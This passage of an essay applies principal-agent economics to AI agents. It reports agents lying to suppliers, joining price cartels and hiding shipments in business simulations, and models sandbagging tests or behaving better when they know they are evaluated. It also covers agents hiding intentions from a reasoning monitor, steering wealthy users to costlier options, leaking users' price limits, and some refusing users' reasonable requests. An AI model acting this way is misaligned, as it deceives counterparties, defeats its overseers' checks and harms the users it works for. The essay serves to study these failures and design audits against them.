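The firm needs the agent to be both honest and obedient and, as in Tian's framework, has to deter it from combining a lie with disobedience. For example, an agent could pretend to be too weak to negotiate with large suppliers, get the looser supervision that the firm gives to harmless agents, and then sign a contract that no weak agent could have negotiated. Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the revelation principle, which shows that the firm can still limit its search to rules under which every type of agent reports truthfully and follows its instructions.

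In their application to testing, an agent's ability is the largest action it can carry out, and its test result determines its cap. Suppose a weaker agent can arrange repairs costing up to $800 and an abler one can handle any repair. Each type is equally likely. The results depend on which of them has the larger bias:

| | Weaker agent overspends by | Abler agent overspends by | Best caps if the firm knew each agent's type | Best caps using tests |
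|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abler agents are less biased | $400 | $100 | $600 weaker, $900 abler | $600 weaker, $900 abler |
| Abler agents are more biased | $100 | $400 | $800 weaker, $600 abler | About $710 for both |

If abler agents are less biased, the firm wants to give them more freedom. They benefit from that freedom, so they have an incentive to pass the test. The weaker agent would also gain from the $900 cap, since it could then spend up to $800, but it can't pass, so the test separates the two types perfectly. The firm's expected loss falls from 0.047 with the best common cap to 0.042, the same as if it could observe the agents' biases.

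If abler agents are more biased, the firm would like to give a lower cap to an agent that passes the test. An abler agent that expects this will fail on purpose to get the $800 cap. The firm therefore can't lower the cap as the score rises, and its best remaining option is to give every agent the same cap. The test then doesn't reduce the firm's expected loss, which stays at 0.047. It could have been 0.042 if the abler agent had been unable to fail on purpose.

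Bias could also rise with ability at first and then fall. In that case, the best rule sets a common cap for a middle group of agents and a higher cap for the most able, who can prove they don't belong to that group.

All of this makes the strong assumption that the firm knows how bias varies with ability. It also assumes that the agent acts as if it anticipated the consequences of its score. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. They add that an agent can behave this way without understanding its situation. If developers retrain or withdraw the models they catch misbehaving, the remaining models will tend to be ones that misbehave only when nobody is checking.

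Tests of conduct lack the asymmetry, because a badly behaved model can behave well for the length of a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models a programming task with an obvious way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

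*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit linked Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting how those choices changed. A firm that widens an agent's limits because the agent behaved well in a test needs to know how.

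### Businesses run by AI agents

If more capable agents reliably behaved better, a firm could use capability tests to decide how tightly to limit an agent. The company Andon Labs has produced some evidence on this by letting AI models run businesses, most of them simulated. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a vending machine to run for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The model is told it will be judged solely on its bank balance at the end of the year. In a second version, the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

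These are the average balances of six models, with the conduct that Andon Labs reported for each in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and elsewhere:

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
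| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

Neither simple pattern in the theory fits these results. The two models with the cleanest records had the highest and lowest balances. The balance measures only one kind of ability, but it is the kind a vending machine's owner would care about, and it would have been a poor guide to honesty.

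Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Opus 5.5 clearly met that standard when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked for a discount to $1.00. It didn't get the discount, but it told a competing supplier that $1.00 was its current price, and the competitor matched it.

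That lie made money for the owner, so the agent had no bias if only the bank balance counts. It was biased against other things an owner would normally want, such as keeping suppliers' trust and obeying the law on price-fixing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about measured and unmeasured tasks applies fairly strongly here, because the models were told that only one thing would count.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also invented bids, broke truces and ignored refunds, but cautions that a simulation doesn't prove a model would behave the same way in a live business. Some models suspect that they're in a simulation. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), says that when Andon Labs tested Fable 5.2, the model remembered reading the paper about the benchmark and assumed that suppliers going out of business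 and customers complaining were part of the test. It came twelfth, partly because its orders were too small to get wholesale prices. A model that thinks its suppliers are imaginary might lie to them more freely, or it might behave unusually well because it expects an examiner to read its emails.

A spending cap would not have prevented any of the lies, since the agents were trying to spend less. The owner would also have to restrict what the agent may write. Software could hold back any email that quotes a competing price unless the figure matches an invoice or a real offer. That would have stopped the soda lie, but it is much harder to write a rule that recognises every proposal to form a cartel.

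The owner also may not choose the model. A year of the simulation cost $810 in computing with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, the model that lied. An owner who received the profits and paid for the computing would still do slightly better with Astra. An operator that paid for the computing but received a flat fee would prefer Sol.

### Real shops and customers

In real shops, AI agents have mostly had the opposite problem. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic gave it a starting balance, warned that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero, and let it hire people from Andon Labs by the hour for physical work. Employees soon talked it into giving discounts and free goods. Anthropic thought missing tools were a likely reason for its struggles. For the second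 phase, Anthropic improved the agent's web search and browsing and added a second AI agent as chief executive.

Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a similar machine went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock. Nobody had asked the agent to be generous, and the giveaway clearly didn't serve the owner.

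The model with a spending cap assumes that the firm knows the direction of the agent's bias. If the agent is equally likely to spend $200 too much or $200 too little, the firm needs a floor as well as a cap, and the best range in the repair example is $200 to $800. For a shop, the obvious floor is a rule against selling below cost without a human's approval. This rule would have stopped the employees and reporters from haggling the agent into selling at a loss, although they might have persuaded it to record the wrong cost.

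There is still little evidence from real businesses of agents cheating suppliers or customers, but these businesses are so small that the agents have had few opportunities to do so. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covered seven vending machines with total sales of just over $14,000. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google devise and run real businesses. The fifteen businesses listed had made twelve sales between them, and all had lost money. The largest loss was $503, on printed programmes for funerals.

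The simulated results may be a better guide to larger businesses, where agents negotiate with many suppliers and meet other agents. Herrmann and colleagues point out that a more capable agent faces different decisions than its principal would have, and this can be a reason not to delegate even to an agent that decides well. For example, an agent running a vending machine might have to decide whether to join a cartel, a decision few owners of a single machine ever face.

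### Whether developers can retrain the agent instead

One objection to this approach is that an AI developer can change an agent's objective, whereas an employer has to design contracts and limits around what a worker wants. A developer that finds its model overspending can train it to stop and apply the correction to every copy at once. Rewards in training cost the developer nothing, so it pays the agent no rent.

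The objection is right if the developer knows the bias. Suppose the developer knows that its repair agent always overspends by $200. It can subtract a penalty from the training reward for every dollar spent, just large enough to lower the agent's preferred amount by $200. If training works as intended, the penalty lowers the expected loss from 0.04 to zero, while the best cap lowers it only to 0.029.

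Vending-Bench offers a possible example. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every Arena game it played. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. The two models faced different competitors, but such a complete reversal is unlikely to be an accident. Opus 5.5 also made about $1,900 less than Opus 5 in the single-player version, which has no cartels to join, but results vary so much between runs that the difference could be chance.

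But Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. Corrections also don't always carry over to the next model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, a Claude model released in June 2026, returned to deceptive negotiating tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. OpenAI's Astra never lied, but its later model Sol did. A firm that upgrades its agent may therefore have to start checking again, whereas a worker who learns not to lie to suppliers usually remembers it the next year.

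Retraining is also less effective when the developer doesn't know the bias precisely. If the agent is equally likely to have no bias or to overspend by $400, the developer can correct for the average of $200, but the agent will then spend either $200 too little or $200 too much. The expected loss is 0.04, only slightly better than the 0.044 from a cap alone. Adding a permitted range of $200 to $800 after the retraining lowers the loss to 0.029, which is better than either remedy achieves alone.

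A reward must also be based on what the developer can measure. Bergemann and colleagues show that a designer who could measure every action and the facts behind it could get exactly the conduct it wanted. A developer that could recognise the right amount to spend on every repair could train the agent to spend it, but in practice developers will often rely on graders that miss things. Training against an imperfect grader may teach the model to hide its misconduct. Bergemann and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning learned to conceal its intentions while still exploiting the task. Fable 5.2's drop from 34% to 7% when it knew about the test could result from such training, although peralice's experiment can't establish the cause.

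The users and firms that bear the losses usually can't retrain the model, so they depend on the developer, whose aims may differ from theirs. An operator that earns commissions could use the same methods to make an agent better at steering users, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a tougher and less honest bargainer using only a small open model. Retraining therefore solves the principal-agent problem for the developer but not for the user.

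She can still benefit from retraining by adjusting her limits. If retraining halves the repair agent's overspending from $200 to $100, the best cap rises from $800 to $900. She should raise the cap only once her own purchases, or somebody without a stake in the result, provide evidence that the bias has fallen.

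## What an agent does with information about its own user

A user can limit what information an agent has as well as what it may do. In the standard model, the agent has information that the principal lacks, but a personal agent also has private information about the user, such as her income, how urgently she needs something and the most she would pay. In May 2026, OpenAI began letting Pro subscribers in the United States link ChatGPT to accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions (Quartz, 2026). ChatGPT can then read the balances, transactions, investments and debts in those accounts, but it can't move money.

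Information about its user makes a loyal agent more useful. If the agent knows that its user would pay up to $250 for a vacuum cleaner, it can accept an offer of $240 when nothing cheaper suits her, instead of buying nothing.

The same fact is valuable to a seller. Suppose a seller can supply the vacuum cleaner for $100 and knows only that shoppers' limits are equally likely to fall anywhere from $150 to $250. Its most profitable price is $175, so the woman pays $175 and is $75 better off. If the seller learns her limit, it can charge her $250 and leave her no better off. The $75 is an information rent, like the one the low-cost sourcing agent earned, except that here the user earns it. Her agent can lose her this rent by revealing her limit, or by using the limit to pick a more expensive product than she needs.

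### An AI that may be loyal or opposed

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies how much to reveal to an AI that may be aligned with its user or completely opposed. In its example, a hospital knows what share of its patients need a treatment, but not which ones. The hospital gains 1 for each patient it treats correctly, loses 1 for each patient it treats unnecessarily, and gets 0 for everyone else.

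The hospital chooses which patient attributes to show the AI, which reports how those attributes relate to the need for treatment. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned AI tells the most damaging lie that agrees with the figures the hospital already has, because the hospital would notice a discrepancy. The hospital then treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need treatment.

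Suppose 25% of the patients need treatment and the hospital reveals only an attribute that singles out 1% of them. In the best case, everybody in that 1% needs treatment and the AI reports it, so the hospital gains 0.01 per patient. In the worst case, none of them do but the AI reports that they all do, so the hospital loses 0.01 per patient. The AI can't get the other 99% treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them, or 49.5% of all patients, need treatment, and the hospital knows that only 25% do.

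An attribute that singles out a larger share q, up to 25%, raises the best case to q and lowers the worst case to −q. If the hospital thinks the AI is misaligned with probability α and expects the extreme outcome either way, its expected gain is

(1 − α)q − αq = (1 − 2α)q.

With α at 10%, the 1% attribute is worth 0.008 per patient and a 25% attribute is worth 0.2. The hospital should therefore reveal as much as is useful if α is below one half, and nothing if α is above it. Revealing a small attribute makes sense for a hospital that refuses to risk more than a certain amount of harm, however unlikely that harm is.

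The trade-off gets worse when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to 50%. Suppose 40% need treatment and the attribute splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. A misaligned AI can report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do, which agrees with the overall figure of 40%. If in fact everybody in the smaller group needs treatment, the hospital treats the 60% who don't need it and none of the 40% who do. An attribute that singled out just under 20% of patients would have kept the possible gain and loss at 0.2 each, while singling out 40% raises the possible gain to 0.4 and the possible loss to 0.6.

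The model also applies fairly well to a firm that makes many similar purchases. If a firm knows that about 250 of its 1,000 printers need a service, and lets an AI adviser see a fault code that appears on ten of them, at worst it pays for ten unnecessary services.

Fudenberg and Liang's analysis carries over less well to a woman buying one vacuum cleaner. She has no overall figure to check the agent's advice against, and the agent may buy without asking her. The analysis also measures an attribute only by how many patients it separates from the rest. For a shopper, what the attribute reveals matters more. Her income, for example, affects how much an agent could overspend on every purchase she makes. Most commercial agents are also neither loyal nor hostile, but Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work and note that one step of their proof fails if a partly aligned AI is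 possible. Even so, each extra fact an agent has about its user can raise both the benefit from a good agent and the damage from a bad one.

### Identical requests from rich and poor users

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested how agents use information about a user's finances when nobody pays them to steer the user. They ran 325,000 trials with 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. The 32 synthetic users, all called Alex, covered every combination of five attributes with two values each: finances (wealthy or struggling), job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood.

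The agent searched a fixed list of 200 options and recommended five. The flights went from Denver to Chicago and cost $91 to $883. The health insurance plans cost $85 to $1,350 a month. The computer science doctorates had a net cost of up to $61,000 a year, though some paid the student up to $20,000. Rich and poor users made the same four requests: any suitable option, the cheapest, the best, and one within a limit (a price cap, or full funding for a doctorate).

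Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every domain with reliable data. These are the differences in average price for some of the models when the agent could look up all five attributes:

| Model | Flight | Insurance, per month | Doctorate, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | Unreliable data |
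| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Most of the price difference between rich and poor users came from more expensive recommendations to the rich. Compared with an agent that had no information about the user, the average recommended flight was $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for poor ones. Insurance was $172 more expensive for wealthy users and $14 cheaper for poor ones, though the $14 difference could be due to chance.

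An agent can read about its user's finances without steering the user. GPT-5-nano looked up the finances in 87% of trials, but its flight recommendations hardly changed. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, also had a small flight gap ($14), but it looked up the finances in only 30% of trials.

In other trials, the agent had no profile and had to work out the user's situation from an inbox of ten emails, two for each attribute. The subject lines were the same for rich and poor users. Under "Your Annual Tax Filing", for example, one user had $847,000 in capital gains and another had wages of $31,400. The flight gaps depended heavily on how many emails the agent could open:

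| Model | Subject lines only | Two emails | All ten emails | Full profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −$2 | $248 | $59 | $198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −$1 | $175 | $91 | $177 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0 | $149 | $41 | $92 |
| GPT-5 | $1 | $68 | $23 | $107 |

For three of these models, the gap under a strict reading limit was about as large as the gap with the full profile, or larger. When limited to two emails, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the two financial ones in 97% of trials, so it had information about the user's finances and little else. A real inbox has thousands of messages, few of them as revealing as these, which could weaken the effect. But an agent that can search the inbox could still find the tax return directly.

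### What richer users want and what they asked for

A gap is not necessarily harmful. If Alex only asks for a flight to Chicago, a wealthy Alex may well prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and a poor Alex may be glad to save the money. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that their experiment can't settle this, since synthetic users don't benefit from a better flight.

The benign explanation is less convincing for insurance. The agents tended to recommend lower deductibles (the amount patients pay before the insurer contributes) to wealthy people. But people with savings can more easily afford a high deductible, so it is far from obvious that the wealthy need the more comprehensive plan.

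When recommending degrees, agents tended to direct richer users to higher-ranked schools and poorer users to fully funded places. That could save a poor student from debt or deprive her of a better option. The earlier *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that a Mistral model recommended universities with a 41% lower reputation score to "low-class" profiles than to "high-class" ones, although many leading universities offer scholarships.

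A request for the cheapest flight has no such ambiguity, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users who made it and $128 to poor ones. The agent had to list five flights, so even one that followed the request would have averaged more than the $91 minimum. That can't explain the difference between the two groups, because the same flights were available to both. Models rarely told wealthy users that they had weighed other factors against the price.

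The corresponding gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus had the largest overall gap, but most of it probably came from requests that left the price open, where a gap may be what the user wants. Ranking models by overall gap would make Opus look worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though Gemini did far more to override an explicit instruction.

A price cap worked better than the word "cheapest". When the request was for a flight under $200, the gap almost disappeared for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" relative to what it thinks the user can afford. A specific price is less open to interpretation.

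In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) found a similar pattern with restaurants. They gave five models lists of 100 real restaurants in a neighbourhood and asked for ten recommendations for each of 320 user profiles. Customers spent 116.8% more per visit at the restaurants recommended to people earning over $200,000 than at those recommended to people earning under $25,000. The models included GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are newer than the models in the flight experiment.

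Chen and colleagues then stated the same budget for every user, high enough that it ruled out few restaurants. The richest profiles still got restaurants that cost $13.30 more per visit than those the poorest profiles got, so the models were responding to more than what people could afford. Chen and colleagues call this remaining gap bias, but it could also reflect real differences in taste, since nobody had asked for the cheapest meal. Their result also helps to explain why the $200 cap on flights worked. The cap excluded about three quarters of the flights, whereas a generous budget leaves the agent with almost as many options as before.

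Asking another company's agent for a second opinion may not reveal the steering. In Priyanshu and colleagues' experiment, the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models were highly correlated in which users they gave expensive recommendations. Two agents may therefore agree on a $300 flight because they made the same assumption about the customer.

### Withholding the data

The obvious remedy is to hide the user's finances from the agent. When Priyanshu and colleagues did this and left the other four profile attributes available, the flight gap fell to between −$11 and $17 for all 13 models. For Opus 4.8, it dropped from $198 to $4.

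This result is weaker evidence for blocking than it appears, because the study's design almost guaranteed it. The 32 users covered every combination of attributes, so hourly workers in poor neighbourhoods were as common among the wealthy users as among the struggling ones. Once the finances were hidden, nothing else in the profile indicated which group a user belonged to. In real life, executives in expensive neighbourhoods usually have more money than hourly workers in cheap ones, so an agent could still make a good guess about a user's finances from their job and address.

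Blocking other attributes generally left the gap in place and sometimes widened it. When GPT-5.5 couldn't see the user's job, its insurance gap rose by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. The gap rose by 12% or 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Opus 4.8, but fell from $124 to $105 for GPT-5-mini. One possible reason for the increases is that knowing a user's job can reduce the effect of their bank balance on the recommendation. For example, an agent may be less likely to recommend an expensive plan to a wealthy user if it can see that the user has an hourly job.

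Hiding the finances also has a drawback, since a loyal agent could have used them to find a student a funded place. The drawback may be small for flights and insurance. When users expressed no preference about price, knowing their finances hardly changed what agents recommended to poor users, but moved the recommendations for rich users up by about 36 percentile points on the price list.

A user can often give an agent an instruction instead of the private information behind it. An agent told to find a flight under $200 doesn't need to see the user's bank statement. It might need the statement to plan a year of travel, because the right limit for each trip would depend on how much money was left.

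### Telling the other side the user's limit

An agent may reveal its user's price limit to the other party even if it never uses that limit against the user itself. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes an agent selling a used car with an asking price of $15,000. The owner would accept $12,000 and has told the agent to keep that secret. A buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, and the agent answers truthfully. Language models learn to help whoever is talking to them, which in a negotiation is often the other party.

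In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models in simulated disputes and sales involving, for example, refunds, medical bills and bicycles. Depending on the model, the agent disclosed the user's reservation price, the worst price the user would accept, in 2% to 80% of negotiations. In 16 of the 17 models, agents disclosed this limit more often than they agreed to a deal that broke it. One agent asked an internet provider for a $165 credit but added that its client needed at least $145, and it got $145.

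Liu measured the harm from disclosing a user's limit with a simple rule-based negotiator that normally captured 70% of the gains available above that limit. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the negotiator captured none. Two language models lost about 30 percentage points when Liu added such a sentence to deals in which they would otherwise have kept the limit secret. These losses are close to a worst case because the opponent was a script that offered exactly the disclosed limit and never changed its offer.

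Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery experiments suggested that today's language models are less exploitative opponents. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that agents given the other side's preferences understood them accurately but didn't reliably get better deals. These findings offer users limited reassurance, because a seller can exploit a leak without a skilful language model, as Liu's script does with a fixed rule.

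It is also hard to make an agent discreet without making it unhelpful. Li and Shi tested 13 models, and nine failed their user in under 20% of trials. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing the user's own reasonable requests, such as to summarise her notes. Li and Shi's two remedies, loyalty rules in the prompt and extra training, either reduced leaks and increased refusals or did the reverse. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem.

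An agent can reveal its user's spending limit without stating it. In an experiment in *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a buyer's agent discussed headphones with a seller's agent, and another model estimated from their conversation the most the buyer would pay. Some buyers' agents had a confidential budget between $50 and $500. Others had only a description of the customer, such as a graduate student or a serious audiophile, which Alavi and Nozari had matched to one of the same amounts.

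Agents revealed far more about a customer's spending limit when they had a description of the customer than when they had a confidential budget. For every extra dollar in the customer's supposed limit, the estimate rose by $1.00 when the agent had a description and by 21 cents when it had a confidential number. Removing every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversation lowered the first figure only to 93 cents, because the agent's questions still revealed the limit. An agent shopping for an audiophile asks about sound quality, while one shopping for a student asks whether the better model is worth another $40.

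Alavi and Nozari conclude that this leak comes from the agent doing its job well, so telling it to be discreet can't stop the leak. They suggest changing how agents shop, for example by using an intermediary that hides who the customer is, though this would make the service less personal. But they used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for the buyer, the seller and the reader, and they chose the limits themselves. The reader may therefore have recovered a stereotype that all three shared, and it would probably have been wrong about a real student who had saved $400 for headphones.

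A cautious user can understate her limit to the agent. The woman who would pay $250 for a vacuum cleaner could set the limit at $200 and ask the agent to check with her before going higher. If the agent leaks that number, the seller in the earlier example might charge her $200 instead of $175, but not $250. But she may have to approve a few purchases herself, and each time the agent asks her, an attentive seller could infer that $200 was not her real limit.

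## Audits, penalties and legal duties

Limits on what an agent may spend or learn reduce the harm it can do, but they don't show whether it is telling the truth. Sometimes the principal can check. In the printer-paper example, the firm could ask to see the sourcing service's supplier invoices. Checking costs money, but the threat of a check can replace the rent the firm would otherwise pay for an honest answer.

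### Auditing the sourcing service

The service's cost is equally likely to be $2 or $4 a pack, and without audits the firm earns $20 on average. Suppose an audit costs the firm $4 and always reveals the true cost, and the contract can fine the service up to $16 for a false report. Laffont and Martimort show that the firm never needs to audit a low-cost report, because a high-cost service would lose money by reporting a low cost. The firm should audit high-cost reports at random, with a probability p that it commits to in advance.

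A low-cost service that claims a high cost gains $2 on each of the q₂ packs in the high-cost contract, but it expects to pay 16p in fines. Its rent only has to cover the difference, 2q₂ − 16p, which reaches zero at

p = q₂/8.

Auditing up to that point is worthwhile, because each extra percentage point costs the firm 4 cents when the cost is high and saves it 16 cents of rent when the cost is low.

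Without audits, each extra pack in the high-cost contract added $2 to the rent. With audits, the firm instead has to audit 12.5 percentage points more often for each extra pack, which costs 50 cents. The firm therefore buys until the next pack is worth $4.50, which gives q₂ = 5.5 and p = 11/16. A low-cost service that claimed to have high costs would gain $11 on the packs and lose $11 in fines on average, so it reports its cost truthfully without any rent.

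| Arrangement | Packs if cost is high | High-cost reports audited | Rent if cost is low | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 4 | none | $8 | $20.00 |
| Fine takes back only the liar's profit | 6 | all | $0 | $23.00 |
| Fine of $16 | 5.5 | 69% | $0 | $23.56 |
| Fine of $32 | 5.75 | 36% | $0 | $24.27 |
| Firm sees the cost | 6 | none needed | $0 | $25.00 |

The firm should set the fine as high as it can. An honest service never pays it, so a larger fine costs the firm nothing and lets it audit less often. Laffont and Martimort call this the Maximal Punishment Principle and credit it to Baron and Besanko.

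### When the fine or the audit falls short

The $16 fine exceeds the $11 profit from lying, so the service needs at least $5 of its own money to pay it. If the firm can take back only that profit, a service caught lying breaks even, and any chance of not being caught makes lying attractive. The firm then does best to audit every high-cost report. It also goes back to ordering 6 packs, because a larger order no longer requires more auditing.

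Mistaken audits cause a different problem. Suppose the audit wrongly finds that an honest high-cost service lied one time in ten. The firm then has to pay about $1.20 extra for the order so that an honest service still breaks even on average. A service that falsely reports a high cost also collects the extra money, so the firm has to audit 76% of high-cost reports. If the firm keeps the fines, its profit falls only to $23.41. But an honest service loses almost $15 each time it is wrongly fined, and one that dislikes risk will demand more pay or refuse the contract. A larger fine makes these losses rarer but bigger, so the largest possible fine is no longer clearly the best.

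The firm also has to keep its promise to audit. Under the best contract, only services with high costs report them, so the firm knows what a $4 audit will find before paying for it. But a low-cost service that expects the firm to skip the audit will lie. Laffont and Martimort note that if the firm cannot commit to auditing, it sometimes audits and the low-cost service sometimes lies. With the same two contracts, a third of low-cost services would lie, making one high-cost report in four false. The $16 fine would then just cover the $4 cost of an audit on average, and the firm would earn about $22.60. Hiring an outside auditor, or letting software pick the orders to audit by lottery, would make the promise easier to believe.

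A consumer usually can't fine her agent's operator, but she can stop using the agent. Laffont and Martimort describe work by Bolton and Sharfstein in which a lender's threat to stop financing a borrower has the same effect as an audit. But the lender sees how much the borrower repays, and a consumer rarely has such clear evidence about her agent.

### Testing for overstated token counts

An invoice can show what a pack of paper cost, but researchers have had to develop an equivalent check for AI services. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes a statistical test for catching providers that overstate their token counts.

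An auditor sends the provider a prompt and receives an answer with its reported tokens. Using the model's own probabilities for each next token, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write exactly that text. It keeps a running score that starts at 1 and, after each answer, multiplies the score by

1 + λ × (reported tokens − expected tokens),

where λ determines how strongly the score reacts. If the provider is honest, the differences average out and the expected score stays at 1. The probability that such a score ever passes 20 is then at most 5%, so the auditor can accuse the provider at 20 and know the risk of a false accusation.

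For the small model Llama-3.2-1B, the auditor used a λ of 0.07. If a provider reported exactly three tokens too many in every answer, the score would grow by a factor of 1.21 per answer and pass 20 after 16 answers. With one extra token per answer, it would take 45 answers. Real answers vary, which makes detection less regular. In experiments with simulated providers, the test needed at most about 70 answers to detect each cheating method tried, and it never flagged an honest provider in 150 audits of each of three models.

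The test needs few answers, but the auditor must have the model's next-token probabilities. These are available for open models, but getting them for other models usually requires the provider's cooperation or a legal order. Artola Velasco and colleagues point to a provision of the EU's AI Act that lets authorities see the source code of high-risk systems when other checks have failed, but an ordinary shopping agent would probably not count as high-risk. The auditor also needs the text, so the test can't verify a bill for reasoning that the provider keeps hidden. The test does work on old bills if customers have saved their token reports, so a provider can't avoid detection by starting to report honestly once an audit begins.

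### Paying for a closer look

Unlike a token count, the quality of an answer has no correct value and must be judged, which is expensive to do well. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* proposes using a cheap signal to decide whether to pay for a proper inspection.

One test used 805 prompts and three OpenAI models, and the customer couldn't see which model had answered. The customer could cheaply check whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and could pay more to have a human compare it with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. In the best contract, the customer had only the short answers compared, paying 47 cents for each one that won and 3 cents for each long answer. This led the provider to use GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models. The customer gained $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that didn't use length to decide which answers to compare.

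Short answers were worth inspecting because the cheaper GPT-4o Mini tended to write longer ones than GPT-4o. That difference could disappear with the next model, and a provider could tell the cheaper model to be brief, although its answers would still have to win the comparison. The 14% also depends on assumed values, such as $2 for every winning answer.

In a second case, the cheap signal was the result of two software tests on a model's code, and the inspection consisted of eight more tests. When tests were cheap, the customer did best to inspect code that had passed both of the first tests. At a higher price, it did best to inspect only code that had failed both, and at an even higher price, to inspect nothing. The customer needs no access to the provider's systems to use these contracts, but it must know how often each model passes the tests and how much each model costs to run.

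Inspection can also cost as much as the gain it protects. If a better model is worth $2 more to the customer, costs the provider $1 more and takes a $1 inspection to verify, the customer gains nothing by asking for it. In theory, the customer could inspect very rarely and promise an enormous bonus for a good result. This is the reverse of the Maximal Punishment Principle and fails for a similar reason, because no real customer could pay the bonus. The paper therefore also studies contracts in which an inspection can only reduce the payment.

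*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who must decide which options to inspect when its agent knows what each is worth but may lie. Suppose one of 100 sellers has an offer worth $100 to a firm, the others have nothing useful, and checking a seller costs $3. Checking them one by one would take about 50 checks on average and cost about $150, more than the offer is worth. If the firm instead lets its agent propose one seller, checks that seller and rejects anything worthless, it gains $97, provided the agent prefers a sale to no sale.

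But if a check cost $150, the firm would do better to ignore the agent and pick the option that is best on average. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that neither delegating nor searching can guarantee any fixed share of the best achievable result on its own. If consulting the agent is free, choosing the better of the two guarantees at least a third of that result, and at least half if every option costs the same to inspect. The principal needs to know the range of likely values and the inspection costs, but not the agent's preferences. These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't indicate how well a real shopping agent would do.

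### Measuring the effect of a commission

The remaining tool, the audit in Yao Liu's *TourMart* (2026), tests directly for steering by travel agents that run on language models and earn different commissions from different hotels and airlines. A simulated traveller considers the same package twice, once with a message from an agent told to maximise commission and once with a bare statement of the price, the commission rate and any extras. A second model reads each message and rates the package on qualities such as how well it seems to fit and how risky it seems. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a decision to accept or refuse, and the difference in acceptance rates between the two messages is the measured steering.

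With a Qwen model as the reader, the commission-driven message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points across 143 pairs (p = 0.003). With a Llama model, the increase was 3.5 points, based on only five changed decisions, and was not statistically significant. In a later run with 270 pairs, the increase was 3.0 points (p = 0.008).

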